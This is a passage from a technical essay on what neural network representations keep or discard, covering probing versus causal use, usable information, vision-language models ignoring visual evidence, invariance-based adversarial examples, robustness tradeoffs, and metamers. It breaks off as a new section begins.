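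Redundancy probably explains this tolerance, because independent errors in numbers that carry the same information largely cancel out. In Onoo and colleagues' experiments, layers with more numbers tended to tolerate more noise, although the pattern weakened in deep layers, where recovery was generally worse.

Text recovery from noisy codes was nearly perfect in the lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m, but much less accurate in GPT-2. SIPIT's success shows that GPT-2's hidden states determine the prompt exactly when no noise is added, so the less accurate recovery may come from a lower tolerance for noise, a weaker search or both.

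### Strict merging and loss at finite precision

Von Strauss calculates how much error a set of codes can withstand. Let m be the distance between the two closest codes. If every code moves by less than m/2, all of them remain distinct, but errors of m/2 could move the closest two to the same point. Rounding each of a code's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the code by at most √d · δ/2, so no codes merge if δ is less than m/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, hidden states at least 0.64 apart would remain distinct for any rounding step below 0.01. This limit is for the worst case, and codes can often withstand much more random noise, such as Onoo and colleagues used, because it rarely points straight from one code towards another.

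Von Strauss rounded the hidden states that a version of Llama-3.1-8B produced for up to 100,000 texts. When each number had 256 possible levels (8 bits), no two texts shared a hidden state. With 16 levels (4 bits), 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no such collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The results are compatible because hidden states can still vary finely when the weights are coarse, whereas rounding the hidden states themselves can make different ones identical.

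Some prompts have nearly identical codes even without such coarse rounding. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a prompt with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two codes become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, provided that position signals fade with distance. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) generalises this result beyond repeated last tokens.

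This happens because attention computes weighted averages, and one more token barely changes the average of a long sequence. The average of a zero and 50 ones is 50/51, or about 0.9804. With 51 ones it is 51/52, or about 0.9808. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 251/256.

Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, adding another 1 to a string of about 50 1s changed the final code by little more than the machine's precision. The codes stayed further apart when the digits varied, or when a comma followed every third digit. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees only that distances are greater than zero. It is also consistent with the collision tests, since a random sample of ordinary texts is unlikely to contain two prompts that differ by a single repeated digit.

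With long enough prompts, some must share the same last hidden state because numbers are stored with finite precision. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. Its last hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Possible prompts of 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber possible last hidden states, though nearly all of those prompts are gibberish.

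Whether a code has discarded a feature can thus depend on the number format as well as the weights. In the averaging example, 32-bit arithmetic only suppresses the difference between 50 and 51 ones, while bfloat16 discards it.

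## Information that is present but not used

Rounding erases only very small differences between codes, but a network can also fail to respond to a difference that is large and easy to read. A probe alone cannot detect this, so the test has to be causal. A feature is *used* at a layer if changing only that feature in the layer's code changes the output.

### Reading a feature and relying on it

Suppose a code consists of three numbers, a, b and c, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network outputs the product ab. A linear probe can recover c perfectly, but flipping c never changes the output, so the network does not use it. The product ab fully determines the output, yet under the usual classification loss a linear probe can do no better than assign each of its two values a probability of one half.

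Language models also contain features like c. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's codes, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, and then had BERT predict words from the altered codes. Before the removal, the probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Removing this property changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. That took 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, so some of the damage came from the number of directions removed.

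In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the experimenters hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. A feature that is useless to a network for one task may therefore be slightly useful to it for another.

Elazar and colleagues also state that a model cannot use a property if a probe reads it no better than chance. The product ab is a counterexample when the probe is linear, and Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. They used activation patching, which copies part of the code from one run of a network into another and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. One image contained two shapes, and the other contained only one of them. Copying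 the shared shape's middle-layer code from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes read the count poorly from those codes. In the last layers, probes read the count correctly more than 90% of the time from the codes at the shapes' positions, but copying those codes had no effect because the answer now depended on a separate summary token. With three or four shapes, copying often failed to transfer the full count, so the middle-layer codes probably carry a rough signal rather than an exact number.

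Networks retain unused features partly because nothing in training removes them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe of one such network still identified the tense of other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. In a simpler experiment with strings of letters, networks encoded whether the letter c was present even though the experimenters had inserted it at random. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this information.

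### How powerful the reader is

Whether a code "contains" ab thus depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this dependence explicit. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader may use. H_V(n|z) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any of them achieves when predicting a feature n from the code z, and H_V(n) is the lowest they achieve without seeing the code. The usable information is the difference:

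I_V(z → n) = H_V(n) − H_V(n|z).

If V contains only linear predictors, the three-number code has 1 bit of usable information about c and none about ab. Adding predictors that can multiply raises the usable information about ab to 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. The measure that Kleinman and colleagues applied to the checkerboard task estimates I_V for one family of probes.

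If the reader has no limits, the measure is uninformative for many purposes. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that two codes are then equally useful whenever a one-to-one map connects them. By that standard, every layer of an injective language model is as informative as the prompt.

Computation can create usable information for a limited reader. A layer that computes ab and adds it to the code as a fourth number raises the linear information about ab from 0 bits to 1, although no processing can raise the mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who lacks the time to break the cipher can predict almost nothing from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea by measuring how much structure, as opposed to randomness, an observer with limited computing power can extract from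 data. A change in a probe's score from one layer to the next therefore does not show that the network has gained or lost information.

A network's later layers can also extract only some of the information in a representation. They are more limited than any family of probes because their weights are fixed. An experimenter trains a probe to find one feature, whereas the later layers learned to extract whatever information lowered the loss.

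### Shapes without names

Vision-language models can fail to use visual information that they contain. In the usual design, an image encoder produces a code for each patch of the picture, a small connector network converts these codes into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with direct readouts of their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The complete models did much worse than the readouts, often close to chance. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a third of the questions about artistic style in one benchmark, the language model contained the right information but did not use it in its answer.

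Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that vision-language models use visual detail mainly when they can attach a word to it. In their tests, a model had to decide which of four marked regions in a second picture matched a marked region in the first, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also matched regions without using the model's answer, by choosing the pair with the most similar internal codes in whichever layer worked best.

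With random squiggles, Qwen3VL-2B answered 29.0% of the questions correctly, but comparing its codes gave 74.2%. The comparison had an advantage because the experimenters specified where to look and what to compare. This cannot explain most of the gap, however. The model reached 97.3% on familiar shapes such as stars and circles when it wrote out its reasoning first, so it could evidently find the marked regions and follow the instructions.

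Photographs of ordinary objects gave a smaller difference in the same direction. Some of the marked points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. For named points, Qwen3VL-8B's best written answers were 65.3% correct and comparing its codes was 68.6% correct, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. For unnamed points, the figures were 47.9% and 61.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. The smallest InternVL3.5 model showed the opposite pattern, but its direct answers were barely better than guessing even for named points.

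Written reasoning could lower accuracy on shapes the models had no name for. The 8B model's accuracy on squiggles fell from 57.1% to 37.7% when it reasoned in writing, and Shahgir and colleagues found that the models were inventing misleading descriptions of the shapes.

To test whether names were the cause, they taught Qwen3VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, using exercises that did not involve matching shapes between pictures. Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random character strings, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with ordinary nouns such as "cup". Gemma3-4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but did best with random strings.

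Training directly on the matching task worked even better. After training on 1,000 pairs of squiggles, Qwen3VL-2B scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.4% on small mazes, which it had never trained on. Accuracy fell to about 62% on the most complex squiggles and mazes, still more than twice the score before training. A model that had only memorised names for the training shapes would have had no names for the mazes, so Shahgir and colleagues conclude that training taught it to compare visual detail directly.

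These results are good evidence that the untrained model's code contained detail that its answers did not reflect, but they do not show how much. The trained model's accuracy exceeds the 74.2% from comparing codes, either because measuring similarity misses some of the detail or because training also changed the codes.

### When visual evidence begins to affect the answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced a visual detail through a model's layers to see where it starts to affect the answer. They used 197 pairs of images that differed in a count, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images but in only 6 of the edited ones. "Visual ignorance" refers to cases in which a model represents the relevant evidence but does not use it to determine the answer.

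At each layer they trained a probe to read the count from the code of the prompt's last token, the position from which the model produces its answer. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. For the 7B version of the model, the figure was 62.5%.

For every pair, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the edit moved the probe towards the true count and how far it moved the model's output scores in the same direction. The two shifts were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23, where a shift of one standard deviation in the probe was associated with a shift of 0.12 in the scores, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. The 7B model and LLaVA, a model from another family, also showed weak and variable coupling followed by strong coupling in the late layers.

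An interchange test then checked for cause and effect in the 3B model. While the model processed the ordinary image, the experimenters replaced the last token's code at one layer with the code from the edited image. This moved the scores towards the true count by an average of 0.067 when done just before layer 27, 0.223 just after it, and 0.301 after the last layer. The last figure is the full effect of the edit, because the output depends only on that final code. Less than a quarter of the effect was therefore in place before layer 27, and about three quarters after it. Nearly all of the increase across layer 27 came from its attention step, which brings in information from other positions.

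The earlier layers may still have used the evidence, because a layer's code includes the codes at all positions and the test replaced only one of them. If the replacement comes early, the positions that represent the picture still describe the ordinary ostrich, and later attention steps can read from them again. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared replacing one code with replacing all of them, using pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. When they replaced the codes at all positions with those from a picture of the object in its usual colour, between 60% and 84% of answers changed from the unusual colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's code at the same layer changed at most 1% of answers, and almost the whole effect came from the positions that represent the picture.

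The same experiments suggest that wrong answers about colour do not come from missing information. Across ten models, probes recovered the colour in the picture almost equally well whether the model named that colour or the object's usual one. However, a model may use the colour in computing its scores without changing its answer, as when the picture raises the score for "blue" but "yellow" remains slightly ahead.

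Which information a model relies on also depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. Accuracy was between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models often gave the colour in the picture. When they answered from stored knowledge, they depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of their attention heads. Switching these heads off changed 68% to 96% of such answers to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of answers when the question was about the picture itself. The models in these tests relied too much on the image, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B relied too little on it when counting an ostrich's legs.

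Text-only models can also encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate from several. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer still identified the right candidate in 73.9% of these trials.

### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also looked for visual ignorance in the models' answers, by blurring the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps until even the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. They counted an answer as invariant only if it stayed the same at every step. On average across the benchmarks, 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were invariant, compared with 28.7% from the 7B version and 48.1% from LLaVA. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest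 blur, but 93.3% of the invariant answers were correct.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can reward answers that do not depend on the detail it is meant to test. That is reasonable for questions a model can answer from general knowledge, but the RePOPE figures have another possible explanation. A model might use the detail in every sharp picture and answer "no" whenever it cannot detect the object. Under strong blur it would answer "no" to everything and be right about half the time. The answers that stayed the same would be those that were already "no", and they would be about as accurate as before. An answer that does not change under blur may therefore still have depended on the detail in the sharp picture.

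### Loss between the image encoder and the language model

In some cases the information may disappear before the language model receives it. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the connectors of three models. For each image, they listed the images with the most similar codes before and after the connector, then counted how many appeared in both lists. Roughly 40% to 60% of these nearest neighbours changed for LLaVA and Idefics2, and about 90% changed for Qwen2.5-VL.

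A connector can change which codes are nearest neighbours without losing any information. For example, among three codes at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. If a connector multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the second code moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes the nearest, but dividing that coordinate by 10 restores the original codes. A connector can also lose information without changing the neighbours, for example by deleting a coordinate that varies very little.

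Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that what they call information loss could be a difference in representation. Their retrieval test supports this reading for Qwen2.5-VL. When they searched a collection of bird photographs for similar images, the share of searches that succeeded within the first five results rose from 11.7% with the codes before the connector to 26.4% with those after it, even though this connector changed the codes' neighbours the most. The share fell from 21.8% to 17.2% with LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% with Idefics2.

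Li and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks to reconstruct the encoder's codes from the connector's output, after rescaling both to a standard mean and spread. On one set of photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's connector therefore preserves most of the encoder's code even though the neighbours change. Its output is large enough to do this, because it turns 576 lists of 1,024 numbers into 576 lists of 4,096. The other two connectors return fewer numbers than they receive, so they must give some different codes the same output, though not necessarily the codes of real photographs.

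The high error for Qwen2.5-VL is hard to interpret. If it is an average over numbers with a spread of 1, always predicting the mean would give about the same error. But the retrieval result shows that the connector's output contains visual information, so the reconstruction network must have missed much of it. Li and colleagues say that they cannot separate information loss in the connector from limitations of that network. They found that LLaVA tended to answer less accurately when the patches relevant to a question were harder to reconstruct, which suggests that some of what its connector obscures matters in practice.

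Liu and colleagues compared the image encoder inside a LLaVA model with the original version of the same encoder. On all six of their tests, the original codes did better than those that came out of the connector after further training. In a test of matching points between pictures, the original scored 41.6 and the connector's output scored 36.9, but the best image codes inside the language model scored 46.1. The language model receives the picture only through the connector, so its layers can make information about that picture easier to read but cannot add any. The low score at the connector's output must therefore partly reflect the method used to read the codes. In three tests of outlining objects, no code in the language model regained the original encoder's score, so a real loss of information is more plausible there.

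The connector does not seem to be the main obstacle. Fu and colleagues found that visual information remained accessible throughout the models they tested, and that retraining the language model improved performance more than retraining the encoder or the connector.

### What outputs alone cannot settle

Suppose one network computes the code (a, b, c) and outputs ab, while another computes only (a, b) and outputs the same product. The first keeps c and the second discards it, but their outputs agree on every input, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish the networks. If an output responds to a feature, the earlier layers must carry information about that feature, but if it does not respond, the feature may have been discarded or merely left unused.

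If someone trains a new readout while leaving the encoder unchanged, the first network can learn to report c and the second cannot. An investigator who finds that a model ignores some detail therefore needs access to its codes before calling the detail discarded. A strong enough probe may find the detail in the codes, and changing the code at every position that carries it can then show whether the network uses it. Both steps require someone to have thought of the detail beforehand because, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, a probe can test only for properties that its designer has defined.

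## Invariance to things that matter

*Excess invariance* is invariance to a change that alters the correct answer. A digit classifier should ignore ink colour, for example, but it has excess invariance if it ignores a change in shape that turns one digit into another. Finding excess invariance requires a standard of correctness from outside the network, and the phrase "irrelevant to the goal" does not specify that standard.

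### Labels, tasks and judges

The goal may be to reproduce the training labels, to perform the task the designers had in mind, or to agree with a human judge. Labels determine the right answer only for inputs like those in the training set. The intended task also covers inputs that nobody collected. Few tasks come with a written rule, so researchers often let people decide the right answer.

When two cues always agree in training, a feature can matter to the task without being needed to minimise the loss. Suppose that every 3 in the training images is red, every 7 is green, and each other digit has a colour of its own. Colour and shape then each carry all 3.32 bits of information about the label. Given the colour, shape adds nothing, so I(y; shape | colour) = 0. A classifier that reads only the colour can bring the loss to zero, even though the task is to recognise the shape, and its code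 is sufficient and minimal in the information-theoretic sense. The mistake shows up only on images that break the pairing, such as a red 7, which this classifier labels a 3.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a network fail. In the familiar kind, a change too small for a person to notice alters the network's decision but not the true class. Jacobsen and colleagues defined a complementary kind, the *invariance-based adversarial example*, which has a different true class from the original input but the same code, so the two inputs lie in one preimage. Redrawing a red 3 as a red 7 produces such an example for the colour-only classifier.

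To construct these examples without a search, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that is invertible all the way to its output, whereas *i-RevNet* is invertible only up to its final averaging. The output has as many numbers as the input. Some of them, z_s, are the class scores, and the rest, z_n, are a remainder that plays no part in the decision. For a digit of 784 pixels and ten classes, the remainder has 774 numbers. One can then take the scores of image A and the remainder of image B and run the network backwards:

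x* = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

The new image x* has exactly the scores of A. If it shows what B shows, it is an invariance-based adversarial example.

Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on a task with an exact rule, so they didn't need a human judge. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the classifier has to say which sphere the point is on. The right answer depends on the distance from the centre, and so on all 100 coordinates. On the inner sphere, the squares of the first 50 coordinates add up to at most 1. On the outer sphere they add up to about 50, and practically never to less than 1. A classifier that ignored the other 50 coordinates would therefore make no errors on random points, but it would assign a point on the outer sphere to the inner one if the first 50 coordinates were near zero.

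The trained network had this kind of weakness. It had learned to separate the sampled points, but combining the scores of one point with the remainder of another revealed large regions that it misclassified.

On ImageNet, the combined images looked like the photograph that supplied the remainder, although all 1,000 scores were those of the other photograph. The researchers could therefore change the visible content of almost any image without changing its scores. An invertible network might be unusually prone to this, since everything it leaves out of the scores has to go into the remainder, so they also tested an ordinary ResNet-152. Because that network has no remainder to exchange, they used gradient descent to search for images whose scores matched those of a different photograph. The scores matched only approximately, but the visible content could again belong to a different class.

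This is compatible with the work of Teterwak and colleagues, who recovered much of a photograph's colour and texture from the scores of a ResNet-152. Their generator returned a realistic image typical of the given scores. A preimage can also contain images that are very unusual for those scores, which the generator was not trained to produce.

### What cross-entropy leaves unrewarded

Because the network is invertible, the scores and the remainder together hold all the information the image contains about its class:

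I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

Training with cross-entropy increases the first term. When the scores alone identify every label, the first term is at its maximum and the second is zero. But I(y;z_n), the class information in the remainder taken by itself, may still be large. With the coloured digits, the scores could record the colour and the remainder the shape, so that each holds 3.32 bits about the label. Combining the scores of a red 3 with the remainder of a green 7 and running the network backwards would then produce a red 7, which the network classifies as a 3.

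Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a loss that penalises the class information left in the remainder, which they called *independence cross-entropy*. A second classifier tries to predict the class from z_n, and the network minimises

(loss of the class scores) − (loss of the second classifier).

The second classifier is trained at the same time to minimize its own loss. Suppose the scores have a loss of 0.1 bits. If the second classifier can read the digit from the remainder with a loss of 0.2 bits, the total is −0.1. If the remainder contains nothing about the digit, the second classifier can do no better than 3.32 bits, and the total falls to −3.22. Because an invertible network cannot destroy information, as an ordinary one could, it has to lower the total by moving the class information into the scores or encoding it in a form the second classifier cannot read.

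They tested the loss on images of digits. In the training images, each digit came with an extra cue to its class, such as its own background texture, but in the test images the cue did not predict the class. Networks trained with the new loss made fewer errors than networks trained with cross-entropy.

A theorem gives conditions under which the scores keep all the class information even when the data change. Let I* denote information under the new distribution. The theorem assumes that:

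- training has succeeded completely, so that I(y;z_n) = 0;
- the change in the data does not make the remainder more informative, so that I*(y;z_n) ≤ I(y;z_n);
- the remainder tells no more about the class in combination with the scores than it does alone, so that I*(y;z_n|z_s) ≤ I*(y;z_n).

Chaining these together gives I*(y;z_n|z_s) = 0, and therefore I*(y;z_s) = I*(y;x).

Each assumption can fail. The second classifier is a probe, so it may miss class information that is still in the remainder. The remainder becomes more informative if the new data contain a cue that never varied in training. The last assumption fails if the class depends on whether a random bit in the scores matches a random bit in the remainder, because neither bit alone is informative about the class.

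Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the scores contain the information, not that the decisions are correct. If the scores reflect both colour and shape, a red 7 and a red 3 get different scores and so no longer share a score preimage, but the network may still score 3 highest for both.

### Images outside the data

Training with cross-entropy does not make the scores and the remainder vary independently across photographs, so pairing the scores of one photograph with the remainder of another may give a combination that no real photograph produces. One can therefore object that the network fails only on images it had no chance to learn about.

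A model can still be wrong about an image unlike any in the dataset, because people can often give the correct label, as they would for a red 7. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, build this into their definitions. They assume an oracle that labels far more inputs than the data contain and puts anything unrecognisable into a garbage class, which does not count as a change of class. The mixed ImageNet images look like photographs of recognisable things, so errors on them count. This answers the objection that the errors are not real, but it does not show how often such images would turn up in use.

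*un²CLIP* (2025) tests CLIP, a network trained to give images and their captions similar codes, on pairs of ordinary photographs. The pairs were chosen because CLIP places the two images close together while DINOv2 places them far apart. They cover nine kinds of visual difference, and a network passes only if it matches both images to the right captions. Fine-tuning CLIP with the paper's method improved the average result, which is some evidence that at least some of this invariance came from training and not from a limit of the architecture.

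Networks treat many inputs as members of a class when they belong to none. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a blank white image and changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping a change only if it brought the image's code closer to a target. With about 0.3% of the values changed, the image still looked blank apart from a few coloured dots, but OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked the intended caption first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The average similarity to the caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. The method also worked on DINOv3, which learns from images alone.

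A search engine that ranks images by this score would treat both the nearly blank image and the photograph as good matches for the caption. But this doesn't show that the encoder merged the two images. The score is the cosine of the angle between two codes, and two codes that each have a cosine of 0.33 with the same caption can have any cosine from about −0.78 to 1 with each other. The nearly blank image is also not an invariance-based adversarial example, because it belongs in the garbage class.

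### The cost of robustness

Defences against ordinary adversarial examples usually train a network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. Tramèr and colleagues show that this can create excess invariance. They test whether the network's decision stays the same, instead of its code, when an image is changed by at most a distance ε. Without this limit the test would be trivial, because any 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance-based adversarial example for every correctly classified 8.

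Simple distances between images do not match differences in meaning. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 sideways can alter more pixels and leave it a 3. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. A network robust only to changes smaller than ε*(x) may still misclassify the shifted 3, while a network robust to larger changes must give the 5 the same label as the 3. A distance that always put members of the same class closer than members of other classes would avoid this dilemma, but finding one is as hard as solving the task, because it could be used to classify every input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

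Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST by taking a digit, finding the most similar image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and altering the digit to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. They then kept the images that people assigned to a new class. When the limit was on the number of altered pixels, an undefended network gave the new label to 80% of these images, and three defended networks gave it to between 38% and 58%. Networks trained to resist larger changes did worse on these images than those trained to resist smaller ones.

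One defence came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 altered digits within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, the match was 12%. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same, and for many of these images the correct label had changed.

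A network can be this invariant and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with a simple model, in which z is +1 or −1 and the true class is the sign of a feature x₁ = z/2. A second feature, x₂ = ±1, is almost unrelated to the class in general, but nearly always equals z in a cleaned-up dataset. On that dataset, a classifier that reads only x₂ is almost always right, and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its output. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ can reverse the true class. The classifier ignores this change, so it is more robust than the task allows, and testing it on data cleaned in the same way cannot reveal the problem. MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in the dataset, though presumably not in general.

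Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the excess invariance, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network. All these measurements come from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For photographs they give examples, such as replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple, which can change an image by the same overall amount as adding noise to every pixel.

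Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a relationship that seems to point the other way. They studied the set of all inputs to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed the threshold. They then estimated how many directions the samples spread over, from the variances λ along perpendicular directions:

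d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Four directions with variances 1, 1, 0 and 0 give d = 2. For a standard classifier of small colour photographs, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For the most robust of 18 networks, d was about 250. More robust networks therefore seem to accept a narrower range of inputs as members of a class.

The two findings are compatible. Most of the sampled images look like noise, so they have no true class and fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition. A network can reject more noise and still be too invariant very close to a real digit. The 0.9 confidence threshold also favours robust networks, because they are typically only 60% to 70% confident even about test images they classify correctly, so fewer inputs pass it. If a tiny step from any noise image is enough to pass the threshold, the samples will be nearly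 as spread out as the noise they started from.

Tramèr and colleagues' result also concerns only decisions. They cite earlier work in which pairs of images from different classes with nearly the same scores were harder to find for a robust network than for a standard one. Robust training can thus reduce excess invariance in the scores while increasing it in the decisions.

### Altered pictures and recent models

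Tests of newer vision-language models apply the same logic to more familiar subjects: an experimenter edits a picture so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes too. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to animals, a stripe to sports logos and a row to game boards. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the original pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on a set that combined the altered pictures with modified optical illusions and patterned grids, and 75.70% of their answers matched what general knowledge or the surrounding pattern would predict. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene triggers the familiar answer.

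Later models still make this error. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People find both versions easy. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The usual count made up 77% of their errors on altered pictures, so most were not random miscounts. Models gave the usual count for about two thirds of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open-weight Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy on normal pictures is therefore a poor guide to excess invariance. Most of these tests ran with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four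 models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points.

Showing a model the original picture next to the altered one does not reliably help either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), this raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 points for GPT-5 and 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 still answered only 26.7% of counting questions correctly.

In these cases the invariance is usually in the models' answers rather than their image codes. Vo and colleagues found that linear probes on the models' image encoders identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. When Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 open-weight models' attention to the parts in question, accuracy rose by 3.3 points, although the models received no new information. The small gain shows that some of the evidence, though not necessarily all of it, was available but unused, as in Zhou and colleagues'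 experiments with the three-legged ostrich.

Models that are too invariant to changes of this kind can still be too sensitive to others. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers when a picture moved by a few pixels or a question was reworded. *PARC* (2025) compared harmless rewordings with edits that change the expected answer, and found that 22 models handled the rewordings better. A test therefore has to measure both failures. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the score changes when the caption is paraphrased and how far it drops when the caption becomes false. The second measure is needed to catch a model that gives every caption the same score, since paraphrasing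 would never change that score.

Text-only models show the same pattern. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so there was nothing left to explain. They edited 29 other riddles in the same way. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the edited ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the edited versions, they treated the question as if it still had a trick. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the edited version wrong.

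These models answered without extended reasoning. But *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60% when small edits changed the conditions of elementary school problems. Given the injectivity theorem, it is unlikely that the models made these errors because their hidden states lost a word. The excess invariance probably arises in how a model turns its hidden states into an answer.

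## Whether networks discard what people discard

The edited pictures and riddles tested changes that an experimenter had thought of, but a network may also ignore changes that nobody has thought of. To find some of these, researchers construct an input that differs from a photograph or recording but has nearly the same code, then ask people what they see or hear. They call such an input a *metamer*, a term from the study of colour vision.

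### Lights that look the same

Human colour vision depends on three types of sensor in the eye. Each type takes its own weighted sum of a light's energy across many wavelengths. Two physically different lights look the same if they produce the same three sums.

Suppose, in simplified numbers, that the long-wavelength sensor responds with 1 to a unit of green light, 3 to a unit of yellow and 2 to a unit of red. The medium-wavelength sensor responds to the same lights with 2, 2 and 0, and the short-wavelength sensor responds to none of them. A unit of yellow light then produces the responses (3, 2, 0). A unit of green mixed with a unit of red produces the same responses, (1 + 2, 2 + 0, 0), so the mixture looks yellow. Screens use this effect to show yellow with only red and green light.

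The eye's map from lights to responses is linear, so two lights are metamers when their difference lies in the map's null space. If we describe a light by its energy in 31 bands of wavelength, three sensors leave a null space of at least 28 dimensions. Historically, people observed metamers before they understood this map. As Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) recount in *MAME*, experiments in which different lights looked identical led to the discovery that people do not sense each wavelength separately.

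### Building a metamer of a network

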